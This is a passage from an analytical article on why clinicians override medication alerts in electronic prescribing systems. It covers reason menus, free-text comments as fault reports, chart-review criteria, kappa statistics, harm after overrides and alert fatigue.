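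The lists ranged from 3 to 100 options and contained 177 distinct reasons between them. The researchers grouped these by card sorting, a method in which people put similar items together and revise the groups until they settle. They ended with 12 groups:

| Group | Share of recorded reasons | Sites offering it |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 39.6% | 5 |
| Not clinically significant | 20.5% | 9 |
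| Benefit outweighs risk | 18.2% | 9 |
| Patient tolerated previously | 5.9% | 5 |
| Dose adjusted | 5.1% | 3 |
| Not related to interactions | 4.2% | 7 |
| Alert is not the recipient's responsibility | 2.6% | 4 |
| Not ordering a medication | 2.6% | 2 |
| Agreement, though alert was overridden | 0.6% | 3 |
| See comments | 0.4% | 3 |
| Order is urgent | 0.3% | 4 |
| Error in data | 0.1% | 2 |

These shares reflect the menus as much as the clinicians. No group of reasons was available at every site, and half the sites lacked the most popular one, so a doctor there who planned to monitor the patient had to pick something else or give no reason. Two-thirds of the recorded reasons came from the site with 1.34 million, so the percentages mostly reflect one organisation's list.

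Some options mixed different kinds of answer that an analyst cannot separate afterwards. "Essential therapy, will take precautions" combines a justification with a promise, and "Have adjusted or will adjust dose" covers both a completed change and a planned one.

Half of the distinct reasons (89 of 177) had nothing to do with drug interactions. Clinicians facing an interaction alert could choose "Patient is NOT Pregnant" or "Barrett's Esophagus" as their reason, because many sites used one list for every type of alert. At some sites the software did not allow separate lists, and other sites had not set them up.

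### How recorded reasons mislead

Some clinicians choose any reason that will close the alert. At the ten sites, they chose one of the irrelevant reasons for 84,911 interaction overrides. Those choices are easy to identify, but a careless choice of "benefit outweighs risk" looks the same as a considered one. Wright and colleagues suspect that many users take the first option, though they had no data on how the lists appeared on screen. A hospital could test this by changing the order of the options for some users. If clinicians choose a reason more often when it is listed first, its share reflects the menu's layout as well as clinical judgement. Preselecting an option is riskier still, because clinicians can submit it without looking at the list.

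A list of reasons can also omit the clinician's actual reason or include options that explain nothing. At the two Riyadh hospitals that Alsaidan and colleagues studied, 43% of overrides had the reason "physician approved override", which only restates that the physician overrode the alert. Another 38% had no reason recorded.

Even an option that sounds precise may mean different things to different people. In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides*, Rehr, Wong and colleagues (2018) found that intensive care staff chose "inaccurate warning" for 1% of overrides. Of the alerts reviewed from this group, all 15 interaction alerts were accurate. The staff may have meant that the warnings were unhelpful for patients they were already watching closely.

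Clinicians often justify an override by promising to do something later, and usually nobody checks whether they did. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times, and in 661 cases (89%) the recorded reason was a promise to repeat the measurement, review the chart, talk to the patient or order a different dose. Promises were the usual answer because the only other option on the menu was "other". To learn whether doctors kept them, an analyst would have to look for the repeat measurement or the new order.

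Doctors who override an alert and promise to take a precaution, such as ordering a blood test, can forget to do it even if they meant to. Only one of the ten sites in the study by Wright and colleagues let prescribers order a precaution from within the alert, and only for a few drug interactions. At the other sites, the doctor had to close the alert, finish the prescription and then remember to order the test. Some systems also did not let prescribers stop the patient's existing drug from the alert, so a doctor who agreed with the warning had to override it first and stop the other drug later.

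At the Riyadh hospitals, 68% of the 13,461 free-text override reasons were meaningless, such as "S" or "CCCC". Compulsory fields encourage this because they accept any character. Wright and colleagues did not collect free text because earlier work had found confidential patient information, and sometimes passwords, in it. A hospital that reads such comments therefore needs to restrict who can see them.

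The software can also attach a genuine reason to the wrong alert. If any alert in a prescribing session was critical, the VA system asked for one comment and stored it with every alert in that session. A remark about warfarin could therefore appear as the reason for overriding an alert about an unrelated pair of drugs.

### Angry comments as fault reports

Free text, unlike a menu, lets a clinician report a fault that nobody anticipated. A student reading override comments at Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital network, noticed that some sounded furious. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then investigated whether such comments pointed to malfunctioning alert rules.

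They examined advisories, which are alerts that the hospital builds from rules about a patient's data, for instance to suggest a missing drug or an overdue test. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 of these rules fired at least once, and 120 of them drew ten or more comments, 36,369 in total. A reviewer read up to 50 randomly chosen comments for each rule and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic, and a second reviewer checked the conclusions. They classified a rule as broken if it had fired at least once contrary to its stated logic, and as improvable if it had worked as written but had at least once ignored important information in the chart.

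Of the 120 rules, 62 were broken and 13 improvable. These 75 rules made up 27% of all the rules in use. The true share may be higher, because the reviewers did not examine rules with few comments. A rule counted as "broken" if it misfired even once, so the result does not show what share of the alerts was wrong.

One of the broken rules recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. A clinician replied "On carvedilol!!!!!!!". Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the drug database classed it as an "alpha/beta blocker", and the rule did not include that class. Another rule warned of low or missing potassium results in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when potassium is low. It fired wrongly when the laboratory entered a word such as "hemolyzed", meaning a damaged blood sample, instead of a number.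 After the hospital corrected the rule, its alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week.

A thousand clicks on "not clinically significant" would have shown that clinicians disagreed with the beta blocker rule, but not that carvedilol was missing from it. The comment included a fact that someone could check in the chart within minutes. Because the rule applied the same logic to every patient, one confirmed case revealed an error that could affect anyone taking carvedilol.

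An alert for patients about to have heart bypass surgery had the same omission. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) quotes a user who wrote that the patient had "already received beta blocker". The team found that the alert's drug list lacked carvedilol, a beta blocker. After they added it, the alert fired 97% less often.

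Reading every comment takes time, so Aaron and colleagues tested three ways to choose which rules to examine first. Most of the 120 rules had faults, so a random sample of 20 would have contained about 12 faulty ones.

| How the rules were ranked | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Share of alerts that drew a comment | 8 |
| Share of comments with angry words or punctuation | 16 |
| Share of comments flagged by a statistical classifier | 17 |

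The classifier needed a set of hand-labelled comments to learn from and did little better than the word list. But the researchers built the word list from the same hospital's comments, so it may work less well elsewhere. The hospital eventually chose to read all its comments every day, with the angry ones highlighted.

The number of comments was a poor guide because clinicians also use the box for other things. Rubins and colleagues classified a sample of 200 messages from two large health systems, half of them override comments and half sent through feedback links. In 22% the clinician explained an exception for a particular patient, and in 10% they accepted the alert or supplied the information it asked for. Another 19% reported that the alert had fired wrongly, and 14% that it had reached the wrong person. The two systems collected 623,270 override comments between January 2019 and June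 2022, far more than most hospitals could read closely. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could summarise a year of such comments.

Clinicians send fewer messages through feedback links inside the alert, but those messages reach the team faster. One of the two health systems accidentally released an alert about a class of antidepressants with a test setting that made it fire for every adult. Complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team corrected the alert within four hours. Rubins and colleagues left out drug interaction and other medication warnings, so comments on those may be less informative.

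### A short list in which each answer has a consequence

Wright and colleagues recommend offering a few options tailored to the alert and letting clinicians order precautions directly from the alert window. The following list is an untested example for the woman on warfarin whose doctor prescribes co-trimoxazole.

| Answer | What the doctor adds | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| The alert is wrong about this patient | The error, such as "stopped warfarin in May" | An offer to correct the medication list, and a report to the team that maintains the rules |
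| The alert is right and I accept the risk | A short justification, such as "resistant to the alternatives" | A note to the pharmacist and nurse, and no repeat of the alert on refills |
| I will manage the risk by a named action | An INR test in three to five days, or a lower warfarin dose | The order itself, and a reminder if no result arrives |
| The alert came at the wrong time or to the wrong person | A later time or a colleague's name | A postponed alert, or a request that the colleague must answer |

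The doctor should be able to correct an error without leaving the alert. In the hospital that Rehr and colleagues studied, an older system had offered to delete an allergy from the record when a doctor overrode an alert because the allergy was a mistake. The commercial system that replaced it did not, and clinicians corrected only one allergy-list entry after 48 allergy alerts they called inaccurate. When a doctor reports an error, someone should also review the alert's rule straight away, since one comment was enough to expose the carvedilol error.

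The override reason "accepting the risk" should cover patients who have taken the combination before without trouble, because past tolerance makes harm less likely but doesn't rule it out. Grizzle and colleagues propose that the software stop repeating an alert on refills once the prescriber gives an acceptable reason. Restoring the alert would be prudent if a dose changes or the patient's kidney function worsens. If many doctors accept the risk of the same interaction, the hospital should review some of their patients' charts before removing the alert rule, because these doctors agreed that the danger was real.

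The third answer replaces "will monitor". The software would record it only when the doctor places an order, so an analyst could count monitoring as a response without relying on stated intentions. A doctor who has no alternative antibiotic and also orders an INR test could choose either of the middle two answers. She should choose the third, because someone has to follow up on the order.

When an alert comes at the wrong time or goes to the wrong person, the workflow needs to change. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives the example of an alert about a new inpatient's home medicines, which fires if the physician begins the review before the pharmacist has finished. If clinicians can postpone an alert, there should be a limit. The kidney disease alert had a "remind me next visit" button, and 10% of the 182 recorded uses involved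 more than one click on it. An interaction alert can wait only until the patient is due to take the drug. Passing an alert to a colleague is safe only if the colleague receives it, and at the sites that Wright and colleagues studied, choosing "defer to pharmacist" did not necessarily send the pharmacist anything. Wright and colleagues recommend that the software require the named person to review and approve the order. Whether that review happens before the pharmacy dispenses the drug would depend on the urgency of the case and hospital policy.

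The window should also have a button to continue without giving a reason. The hospital can then measure how often clinicians decline to answer, and the reasons it collects are less likely to include random letters and careless clicks. Grizzle and colleagues would instead make reasons compulsory for less severe interactions too, but prescribers at the VA centres left more than half of the compulsory fields blank.

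## Judging by chart review whether an override was right

When a doctor overrides a warfarin alert and records "will monitor", reviewers cannot tell from the log whether the decision was sound or dangerous. They can find out more from the patient's chart, including laboratory results, earlier prescriptions and notes from the days after the order. They call an override appropriate if it meets stated criteria for a clinically justified decision. The published share of overrides judged appropriate ranges from 0% to 100%, so a study's figure means little unless the reader knows how the reviewers chose their cases and what criteria they used.

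### Carrying out a review

If reviewers draw 100 overrides at random from a hospital's log and judge 70 appropriate, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Reviewing 400 would halve it. The margin is wider if many of the overrides involve the same few patients or doctors.

A random sample will contain few alerts of the rarer types, so reviewers often draw a fixed number from each type instead. They then need to weight the results by each type's share of all overrides. Suppose interaction alerts make up 90% of a hospital's overrides and 80% of those are appropriate, while kidney alerts make up the other 10% and only 20% of those are appropriate. Overall, 74% of the hospital's overrides are appropriate, but an unweighted sample with equal numbers of each type would give 50%.

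Reviewers write separate criteria for each alert type, because a good reason for overriding one type may be irrelevant to another. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* classified an override of an allergy alert as inappropriate if the patient had the documented allergy, the reaction had involved the immune system, the patient had not tolerated the drug since, and no desensitization was under way. An override of a kidney alert was inappropriate if the patient had impaired kidneys and the doctor had not adjusted the dose accordingly.

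Criteria also need time limits and a list of what counts as evidence. For the woman on warfarin, reviewers might accept an INR test within five days or a lower warfarin dose. They should settle this before they read the charts they will count. According to Poly and colleagues, research teams usually revise their criteria until everyone agrees on them. Doing this on practice cases is sensible, but if those cases are included in the final results, the reviewers will seem to agree more than they would on new ones.

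Two reviewers, often a pharmacist and a physician, then judge each chart independently. They should see only what the prescriber could have seen at the time of the order, because an override looks worse to someone who knows that the patient later bled. They record their verdicts before discussing disagreements, and a third reviewer decides the cases they cannot resolve.

Finally, the reviewers compare the recorded reason with what the clinician did. This requires reading chart entries made after the order, so they should judge the decision to override first.

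### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two reviewers who both call most overrides appropriate will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of cases on which the reviewers would agree if each assigned verdicts at random but gave each verdict as often as they usually do. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

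Suppose two reviewers read 100 overrides and each calls 80 of them appropriate. They agree on 84, of which both call 72 appropriate and 12 inappropriate. By chance they would have agreed on 68 (64 appropriate and 4 inappropriate), so κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Now suppose the reviewers in a second pair each call 95 appropriate and agree on 92. They would have agreed on 90.5% by chance, so κ is only 0.16. The second pair agrees more often but has a lower κ because, with few inappropriate overrides, the reviewers had little opportunity to show that they could tell the two kinds apart. A paper should therefore report the raw agreement and the share of cases in each category as well as κ.

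Reviewers can reach a high κ by applying bad criteria consistently. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts* counted an override of an interaction alert as inappropriate if the combination put the patient at risk of the harm the alert warned about, however rare that harm was. The reviewers agreed on 94% of all the overrides in the study, with a κ of 0.87, and judged all 15 interaction overrides inappropriate. Most of the 15 involved drugs that lengthen the QT interval, given to intensive care patients whom staff were already watching closely.

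A larger study by Wong and colleagues, in what appear to be the same six intensive care units over an overlapping period, used more lenient criteria. Its reviewers considered the patient's QT interval before treatment and whether the patient had already tolerated the drug. They judged 82% of interaction overrides appropriate, with a reported κ of 0.89 across all alert types. The samples also differed, because clinicians had labelled the 15 overrides "inaccurate warning". Both teams reported high agreement between reviewers, but this doesn't show which team's criteria a hospital should use.

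### What 496 overrides in Boston can show

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* is a good example because it reports most of the steps. The software at 36 primary care practices in the Partners network produced 24,849 interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011, and clinicians overrode 14,966 of them. The researchers excluded clinicians who had received fewer than 20 alerts, then selected the 62 with the highest override rates. They randomly chose eight overrides from each, 496 in total, and judged 338 (68.2%) to be appropriate.

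The 68.2% figure describes the clinicians who overrode the most alerts, fewer than 4% of the network's 1,718 prescribers. If they overrode so many because they paid little attention, their overrides would include more mistakes than other clinicians' did, and the share of overrides that were right would be higher across the whole network. If their patients happened to trigger more pointless alerts, the network's share could be lower. The sample also includes eight overrides from each clinician, whether that person overrode 20 alerts in three years or several hundred.

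The researchers report that 37 of the 62 clinicians had inappropriately overridden three or more alerts. But about 31 would have done so by chance alone if all 62 had been equally likely to make an inappropriate override.

The appropriateness criteria depended mainly on the pair of drugs. The panel counted an override as inappropriate if the combination raised the risk of any harm on a list. One example was fluoxetine, an antidepressant, with sumatriptan, a migraine drug, because together they can cause serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin activity. But if the clinician's recorded reason was that the patient already tolerated the combination, that there was no reasonable alternative, or "other", the case went to a detailed chart review.

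The published counts suggest that all 78 "already tolerated" overrides and all 80 unexplained "other" overrides were judged appropriate. In at least 146 of the 158 overrides judged inappropriate, the clinician had promised to monitor the patient or adjust the dose. A clinician who chose "other" and typed nothing could therefore be judged more favorably than one who prescribed the same drugs and promised a blood test, so the 68.2% rate of appropriate overrides depends partly on which reasons clinicians picked from a menu.

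A pharmacist then read the charts of the 338 appropriate overrides to see whether the clinicians had done what they said.

| Recorded reason | Overrides | What the reviewer looked for | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | The test, ordered within a set time | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | The dose change, or suitable monitoring | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | Five half-lives of the newer drug had passed | 63 (81%) |
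| Other, with no explanation | 80 | A possible reason in the notes | 70 (88%) |

Clinicians who promised monitoring carried it out in about a third of cases. The true figure may be higher, because some patients may have had tests outside the network. But some of the time limits for monitoring were generous. For warfarin, the reviewer accepted an INR test ordered up to three weeks after the alert. Fourteen of the 496 overrides involved warfarin and co-trimoxazole, and a patient taking both could finish a short course of the antibiotic and bleed well before the three weeks were up.

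The 121 promises of monitoring also exclude the combinations that most needed it. Clinicians promised monitoring in at least 97 of the overrides that the panel had already classed as inappropriate, but the chart review did not cover those, so we don't know whether clinicians were more careful with them.

Across all reasons, the reviewer found the intended action in 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides. If an override counts as appropriate only when the chart also contains evidence of the action, the appropriate share of the original sample falls from 68% to 43%. The follow-through rate was 47% for staff physicians, 83% for nurses and 97% for medical assistants. These groups may have handled different kinds of prescription, so the gap does not necessarily reflect a difference in diligence.

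The study's κ of 0.84 comes from this second stage. A physician independently read 80 of the 338 charts, and κ measures agreement on whether clinicians had carried out their intended actions. It does not measure how reliably the panel sorted the original 496 overrides, although Poly and colleagues list it as agreement on appropriateness.

### Why published shares differ so much

Two larger studies from Boston covered many alert types. In the earlier one, reviewers judged 53% of 600 outpatient overrides from 2009 to 2011 appropriate. Nanji and colleagues then studied a 793-bed teaching hospital and judged about 60% of overrides appropriate. The percentage varied far more between alert types than between the two studies. Formulary alerts in the table suggest a substitute drug that the hospital or insurer prefers.

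| Alert type | Appropriate, outpatients | Appropriate, inpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 92% | 96.5% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% |
| Formulary | 57% | 82.5% |
| Drug interaction | 12% | 62% |
| Age | 39% | 26.4% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2.2% |

The overall share of overrides judged appropriate, like the override rate, depends heavily on the mix of alerts, and it would fall if a hospital switched off its duplicate warnings.

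The outpatient figure of 12% for interactions is surprising next to the 68.2% in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs*, because the two studies almost certainly used the same alerts. They cover the same three years, several researchers worked on both, and both give an override rate of 60.2% for interactions. The outpatient study's totals also imply about 24,900 interaction alerts, close to the 24,849 in the other. Differences in the sampled clinicians might explain part of the gap, but more than 50 percentage points is a lot to attribute to sampling. The teams probably applied different standards to similar decisions. The 12% comes from the table in Poly and colleagues, so it is worth checking against the original study before use.

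The criteria alone can change how many overrides reviewers judge to be right. Suppose doctors overrode 100 alerts about co-trimoxazole and warfarin. In 25 cases the patient had an INR test within five days, in another 35 the test came later but within three weeks, and in 40 there was no test. In 90 of the 100 cases, the doctor had recorded an intention to monitor.

| Criterion for an appropriate override | Appropriate |
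|---|---|
| None, because the combination is too risky | 0 of 100 |
| INR test within five days | 25 of 100 |
| INR test within three weeks | 60 of 100 |
| Recorded intention to monitor | 90 of 100 |

Two reviewers could apply any of these rules with near-perfect agreement. Only the second and third require them to open the chart, and only the second matches how quickly the interaction develops.

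Across the literature, Poly and colleagues give widely quoted ranges for the share of appropriate overrides. Some of these do not match the individual studies in their own table:

| Alert type | Range in the abstract | Range in the table of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 63.4% to 100% | 83% to 100% |
| Drug interaction | 0% to 95% | 0% to 84% |
| Dose | 43.9% to 88.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27% to 87.5% | 12% to 87.5% |
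| Older patients | 14.3% to 57% | 14.3% to 57% |

The review's table lists the 63.4% and the 95% as override rates, from two studies for which it gives no appropriateness results, so they were probably taken from the wrong column. Without them, allergy overrides look consistently appropriate, while the interaction results still cover most of the possible range. The lowest interaction result, 0%, comes from the 15 "inaccurate warning" overrides, a tiny and unusual sample.

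The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on the alerts themselves. In intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital, 27% of overrides of kidney-related alerts were appropriate in 2009 to 2011 and 87.5% in 2016 to 2017. Between those periods, the hospital adopted a commercial system that, unlike the old one, warned about electrolytes such as potassium and magnesium. These clinically unimportant warnings made up half of the kidney overrides in the later study. The share of appropriate overrides could therefore have risen without any change in doctors' judgement.

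A very low share of overrides judged appropriate can result from the review criteria themselves. If the criteria for a kidney alert repeat the alert's own rule, such as requiring a lower dose for every patient below a certain level of kidney function, almost every override of a correctly firing alert will be inappropriate by definition. Reviewers who suspect this should ask a kidney specialist who has not seen the alert to judge the same prescriptions.

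A hospital can also judge overrides while there is still time to change the treatment. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, pharmacists reviewed overrides of very severe interaction alerts and made a recommendation in 3.2% of the cases they reviewed. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. The 3.2% figure implies a much lower rate of problems than most chart reviews do, but the threshold is also higher, because the pharmacist has to think a case is worth raising with a colleague and not just worth recording.

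### Separating the alert from the response

An override can be appropriate because the alert was irrelevant, or because it was relevant but the doctor dealt with the risk in another way. A single percentage of appropriate overrides combines the two cases. McCoy, Waitman and colleagues (2011), in *A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts*, proposed judging the alert and the response separately, and tested the method on alerts for patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

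Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, applied this framework to the Seoul emergency department whose doctors often re-entered orders they had dropped. Three clinicians sorted the sample of 382 alerts, about half of which the log recorded as heeded:

| | Right response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
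| Relevant alert | 13: successful alert | 15: non-adherence |
| Irrelevant alert | 340: justifiable override | 8: unintended adverse consequence |

The reviewers judged only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) to be relevant, but they judged 353 of the responses (92.4%) to be right. They could not decide whether the response was right for six of the irrelevant alerts.

The second percentage comes almost entirely from irrelevant alerts, so it makes the doctors look more reliable than they were. They responded wrongly to 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, or 54%. A high share of appropriate overrides does not prove that doctors paid attention to the alerts, because so few alerts were relevant that overriding all of them unread would also have been right most of the time.

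Reviewers can fill the bottom right cell only if they also examine alerts that doctors heeded. In these eight cases, doctors responded wrongly to an irrelevant alert, for example by dropping or changing a treatment the patient needed. Measured by override rate, these cases would count as successes, and most chart reviews miss them because they sample only overrides.

The log was almost no help in finding the relevant alerts, which made up 7% of those logged as overridden and 7.7% of those logged as heeded. Doctors had re-entered most of the orders whose alerts they had apparently heeded, which helps explain why the two figures are so close.

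The 7.3% is not an estimate of how relevant medication alerts are in general, because Park and colleagues deliberately chose alerts they expected to be less relevant. They also left out interaction alerts and alerts whose appropriateness was hard to judge. They reviewed up to 20 cases of each medication alert regardless of how often it fired, so an alert for sodium bicarbonate that fired 2,125 times has about the same weight as one for ibuprofen that fired 611 times. Their definition of a relevant alert was partly that it had helped the physician with the prescription, which is a demanding test for a passive message.

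Agreement between the three reviewers was modest, with a κ of 0.47 for the relevance of the alert and 0.28 for the response. These values are low partly because the results were lopsided. When more than 90% of responses are right, two reviewers can agree on about nine cases in ten and still have a κ of around 0.3. But the most interesting findings rest on small numbers of cases, so a few changed verdicts would matter. If the panel had classed five of the 15 non-adherent responses as right, doctors would have mishandled 36% of relevant alerts instead of 54%.

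The table also needs some care with interaction alerts. Park and colleagues calculated the override rate by adding non-adherent responses to justifiable overrides. This assumes that a doctor who responds correctly to a relevant alert always changes the order. The doctor who keeps co-trimoxazole and orders an INR test is an exception, because her override belongs in the top left cell. Reviewers of interaction alerts should therefore record whether each alert was relevant, whether the order changed, and whether the patient's care was right.

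### Harm after an override

Patient harm is a partial test of the reviewers' criteria. If reviewers can tell good overrides from bad ones, patients should be harmed more often after the bad ones. Poly and colleagues identified five studies that examined this, and the most detailed results they report are from the intensive care study by Wong and colleagues, which ran from July 2016 to April 2017.

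That study covered 2,448 overrides of selected alerts during 712 patient stays. Two pharmacists judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. In 1,636 cases the patient then received the drug, and one reviewer summarised the relevant parts of the chart. Two other reviewers, who did not know the pharmacists' verdict, decided whether the drug had harmed the patient. They counted 56 adverse drug events. The reported rates were 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

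| Alert type | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides | Events per 100 appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Drug interaction | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Dose | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Older patients | 11.1 | 0 |
| Kidney function | 30.8 | 0 |

The headline figures equal the simple averages of these two columns, so they appear to give every alert type equal weight. Interaction alerts accounted for about 1,800 of the 2,448 overrides and alerts for older patients for only 21, yet each contributes a fifth of the average. The high kidney figure is based on fewer than 40 inappropriate overrides. For a typical inappropriate override in this study, 11.4 events per 100 is therefore a better estimate than 16.5. The event rate for interaction alerts was still almost six times as high after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones.

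Of the 56 events, 52 were "potential", which here means that the patient had a problem that either the drug or something else might have caused. Delirium, for example, can come from a sedative or from the illness that put the patient in intensive care. In medication safety, the term often means instead an error that could have hurt someone but did not. The other four events were definite, and three of those followed allergy alerts, including a flushing reaction to the antibiotic vancomycin. Four events are too few to compare appropriate and inappropriate overrides.

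Many of the events were also laboratory or monitor findings. Of the 56 adverse drug events the researchers counted, 36 were corrected QT intervals above 500 milliseconds. Most patients with a QT interval that long do not develop a dangerous heart rhythm, and the researchers acknowledge that other studies might not count such readings as harm.

The QT readings create a further difficulty, because the criteria for an appropriate override took account of the patient's QT interval before treatment. A patient who started with a long interval was presumably more likely to have an override judged inappropriate, and also more likely to pass 500 milliseconds whatever the doctor prescribed. In the one life-threatening event, for example, the patient arrived with an interval of 535 milliseconds, already over the limit. The doctor overrode an alert about adding trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, to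 the HIV drug ritonavir, while the patient was also receiving quetiapine for agitation. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The override looks unwise, but the interval counted as evidence of harm was abnormal before the override.

Severity of illness could produce a similar link. Very sick patients receive more drugs, clear them less well, and may have no safe alternative. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and a score of organ failure, and the odds of an event were still 6.14 times as high after an inappropriate override. However, they scored organ failure at each patient's first override in the study, so the score misses later deterioration, and they did not adjust for the initial QT interval. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with 2.25 more days in intensive care. A longer stay gives a patient more opportunities to receive a risky prescription, so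 some of this association may run in the opposite direction.

Hindsight could also have affected the results. The reviewers who looked for harm did not know whether an override had been judged appropriate, so that judgment could not sway them. The paper describes no similar precaution for the pharmacists who judged appropriateness. A pharmacist who could see that a patient became confused after a sedative might have been more likely to judge the override inappropriate. That would make inappropriate overrides appear more strongly linked to harm than they were.

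Some of the published statistics also look too precise or too high. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 4.63 to 7.71, but with only 56 events the standard formula gives an interval at least as wide as 3.6 to 10.4. For appropriateness, the reported κ is 0.89 with 92.1% agreement. If both reviewers called most of the overrides appropriate, κ could not have been above about 0.84, and with 82% appropriate it would be about 0.74. For harm, the reported κ is 0.93 with 95.1% agreement, but it would be nearer 0.25 if the reviewers had rated all 1,636 cases, since almost all of them involved no event. The researchers may have calculated κ on a subset or with more categories. Until that is clear, the raw agreement is safer to quote.

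The study may also have missed some harm. It followed patients only until they left the hospital, but muscle damage from a statin interaction can take longer to appear. It excluded patients who left within 24 hours of the override.

Poly and colleagues report that a separate intensive care study of dose alerts also found more events after inappropriate overrides (5.0 per 100) than after appropriate ones (1.3 per 100). The criteria seem to identify riskier prescriptions, so they are useful for deciding which overrides a pharmacist should check first. But Poly and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that inappropriate overrides always lead to potential adverse drug events, because in both studies most inappropriate overrides were followed by no recorded event.

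Neither comparison shows how much harm the doctors would have prevented by heeding the alerts. Patients whose doctors heeded an alert may have received a less effective drug or gone without treatment, and the intensive care study did not follow those patients. To estimate the benefit, researchers would need to compare similar patients whose doctors did and did not see the alert, and count harm from the illness and the alternative treatment as well as from the original drug.

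## Telling poor alerts from inattentive clinicians

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease went into the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), for a routine colonoscopy. That evening he should have taken one tablet of Septra, a brand of co-trimoxazole, the antibiotic in the warfarin example. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that he took 38½ tablets and later felt anxious, confused and numb all over. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) adds that he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived.

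Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at UCSF, wrote a book prompted by the case. Wachter explains in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* that the doctor had not noticed that the order screen was set to milligrams per kilogram instead of milligrams. The software warned the doctor and then the pharmacist of an overdose, and both closed the alert. A nurse then gave the boy the tablets. She later told Wachter she had thought he was a good kid for taking them all.

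Wachter argues that the two dismissals no longer look careless once one knows how many alerts the staff received. In a month, UCSF's doctors received 30,000 alerts. Its pharmacists, who were supposed to catch the doctors' mistakes, received 160,000, more than five times as many. These totals don't show how many alerts each person saw or how many deserved attention.

KFF Health News' *Screen Flashes And Pop-Up Reminders* describes a similar case at another children's hospital. Doctors there missed a warning about a patient's possible reaction to a drug because it appeared among many unnecessary warnings. The patient had a potentially lethal reaction, though the hospital caught the mistake in time.

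In both cases the alert was right and the clinicians did not act on it. The hospital could blame the needless alerts surrounding it or the people who dismissed it. The two explanations call for different remedies, but the override rate would look much the same under either explanation.

### Software, habit or a mixture of causes

*Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Van der Sijs, 2009) reprints a 2006 review that Van der Sijs wrote with three colleagues. The review interprets 17 papers using the psychologist James Reason's model of accidents, and it looks for faults mainly in software and organization. Van der Sijs had led the order entry project at a Rotterdam hospital, where doctors admitted that they often overrode alerts without reading them.

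In Reason's model, an accident happens when several weaknesses line up. An active failure is the mistake itself, such as closing an overdose alert. Error-producing conditions, such as irrelevant warnings, unclear alert text and badly timed interruptions, make the mistake more likely. Latent conditions are gaps left by earlier decisions, such as poor training or a doctor's reliance on a pharmacy check that does not exist.

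The UCSF overdose fits this model well. The unit setting made the wrong dose easy to enter, the volume of alerts made the warning easy to dismiss, and each person could assume someone else had checked the order. The review also cites a British study in which 57% of prescribing errors came from carrying out a sound plan incorrectly, often because the doctor was busy or interrupted. Doctors who make this kind of error already know the right dose, so teaching them more about doses would not help much.

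The model's weakness is that it can be used to explain almost any accident afterwards. It doesn't predict how attentive doctors would be if the software were better, and according to the review, studies of what doctors think when they override alerts were lacking.

In *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017), Baysari and colleagues propose that overriding alerts becomes a habit, which familiar cues trigger with little conscious intention. They object to using the override rate to measure how useful alerts are, because this assumes that clinicians read the alerts and find them irrelevant. If the habit theory is right, a hospital that removes its worst alerts may not regain its clinicians' attention immediately, because the remaining alerts still provide the same cue.

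Overrides may also have no single main cause. The 98 free-text comments from clinicians who overrode the blood pressure alert for kidney patients support this view. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* lists several common themes, including that another doctor was responsible, that the patient could not tolerate the drug, that the clinician disagreed with the advice, and that the alert disrupted the visit. Skill also matters, as some of the junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed did not know how to respond correctly to certain alerts, and one recalled dismissing advice as a beginner without understanding the reason for it. A hospital that counts all these responses together will get a single override rate for several different problems.

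### One rate and three unknowns

A little algebra shows how much an override rate leaves open. Let *p* be the share of alerts that are relevant, *h* the share of relevant alerts that clinicians heed, and *f* the share of irrelevant alerts that they heed. Then:

override rate = 1 − [*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

The bracketed term is the share of all alerts that clinicians heed. The rate on the left comes from a log, but many combinations of *p*, *h* and *f* produce the same rate.

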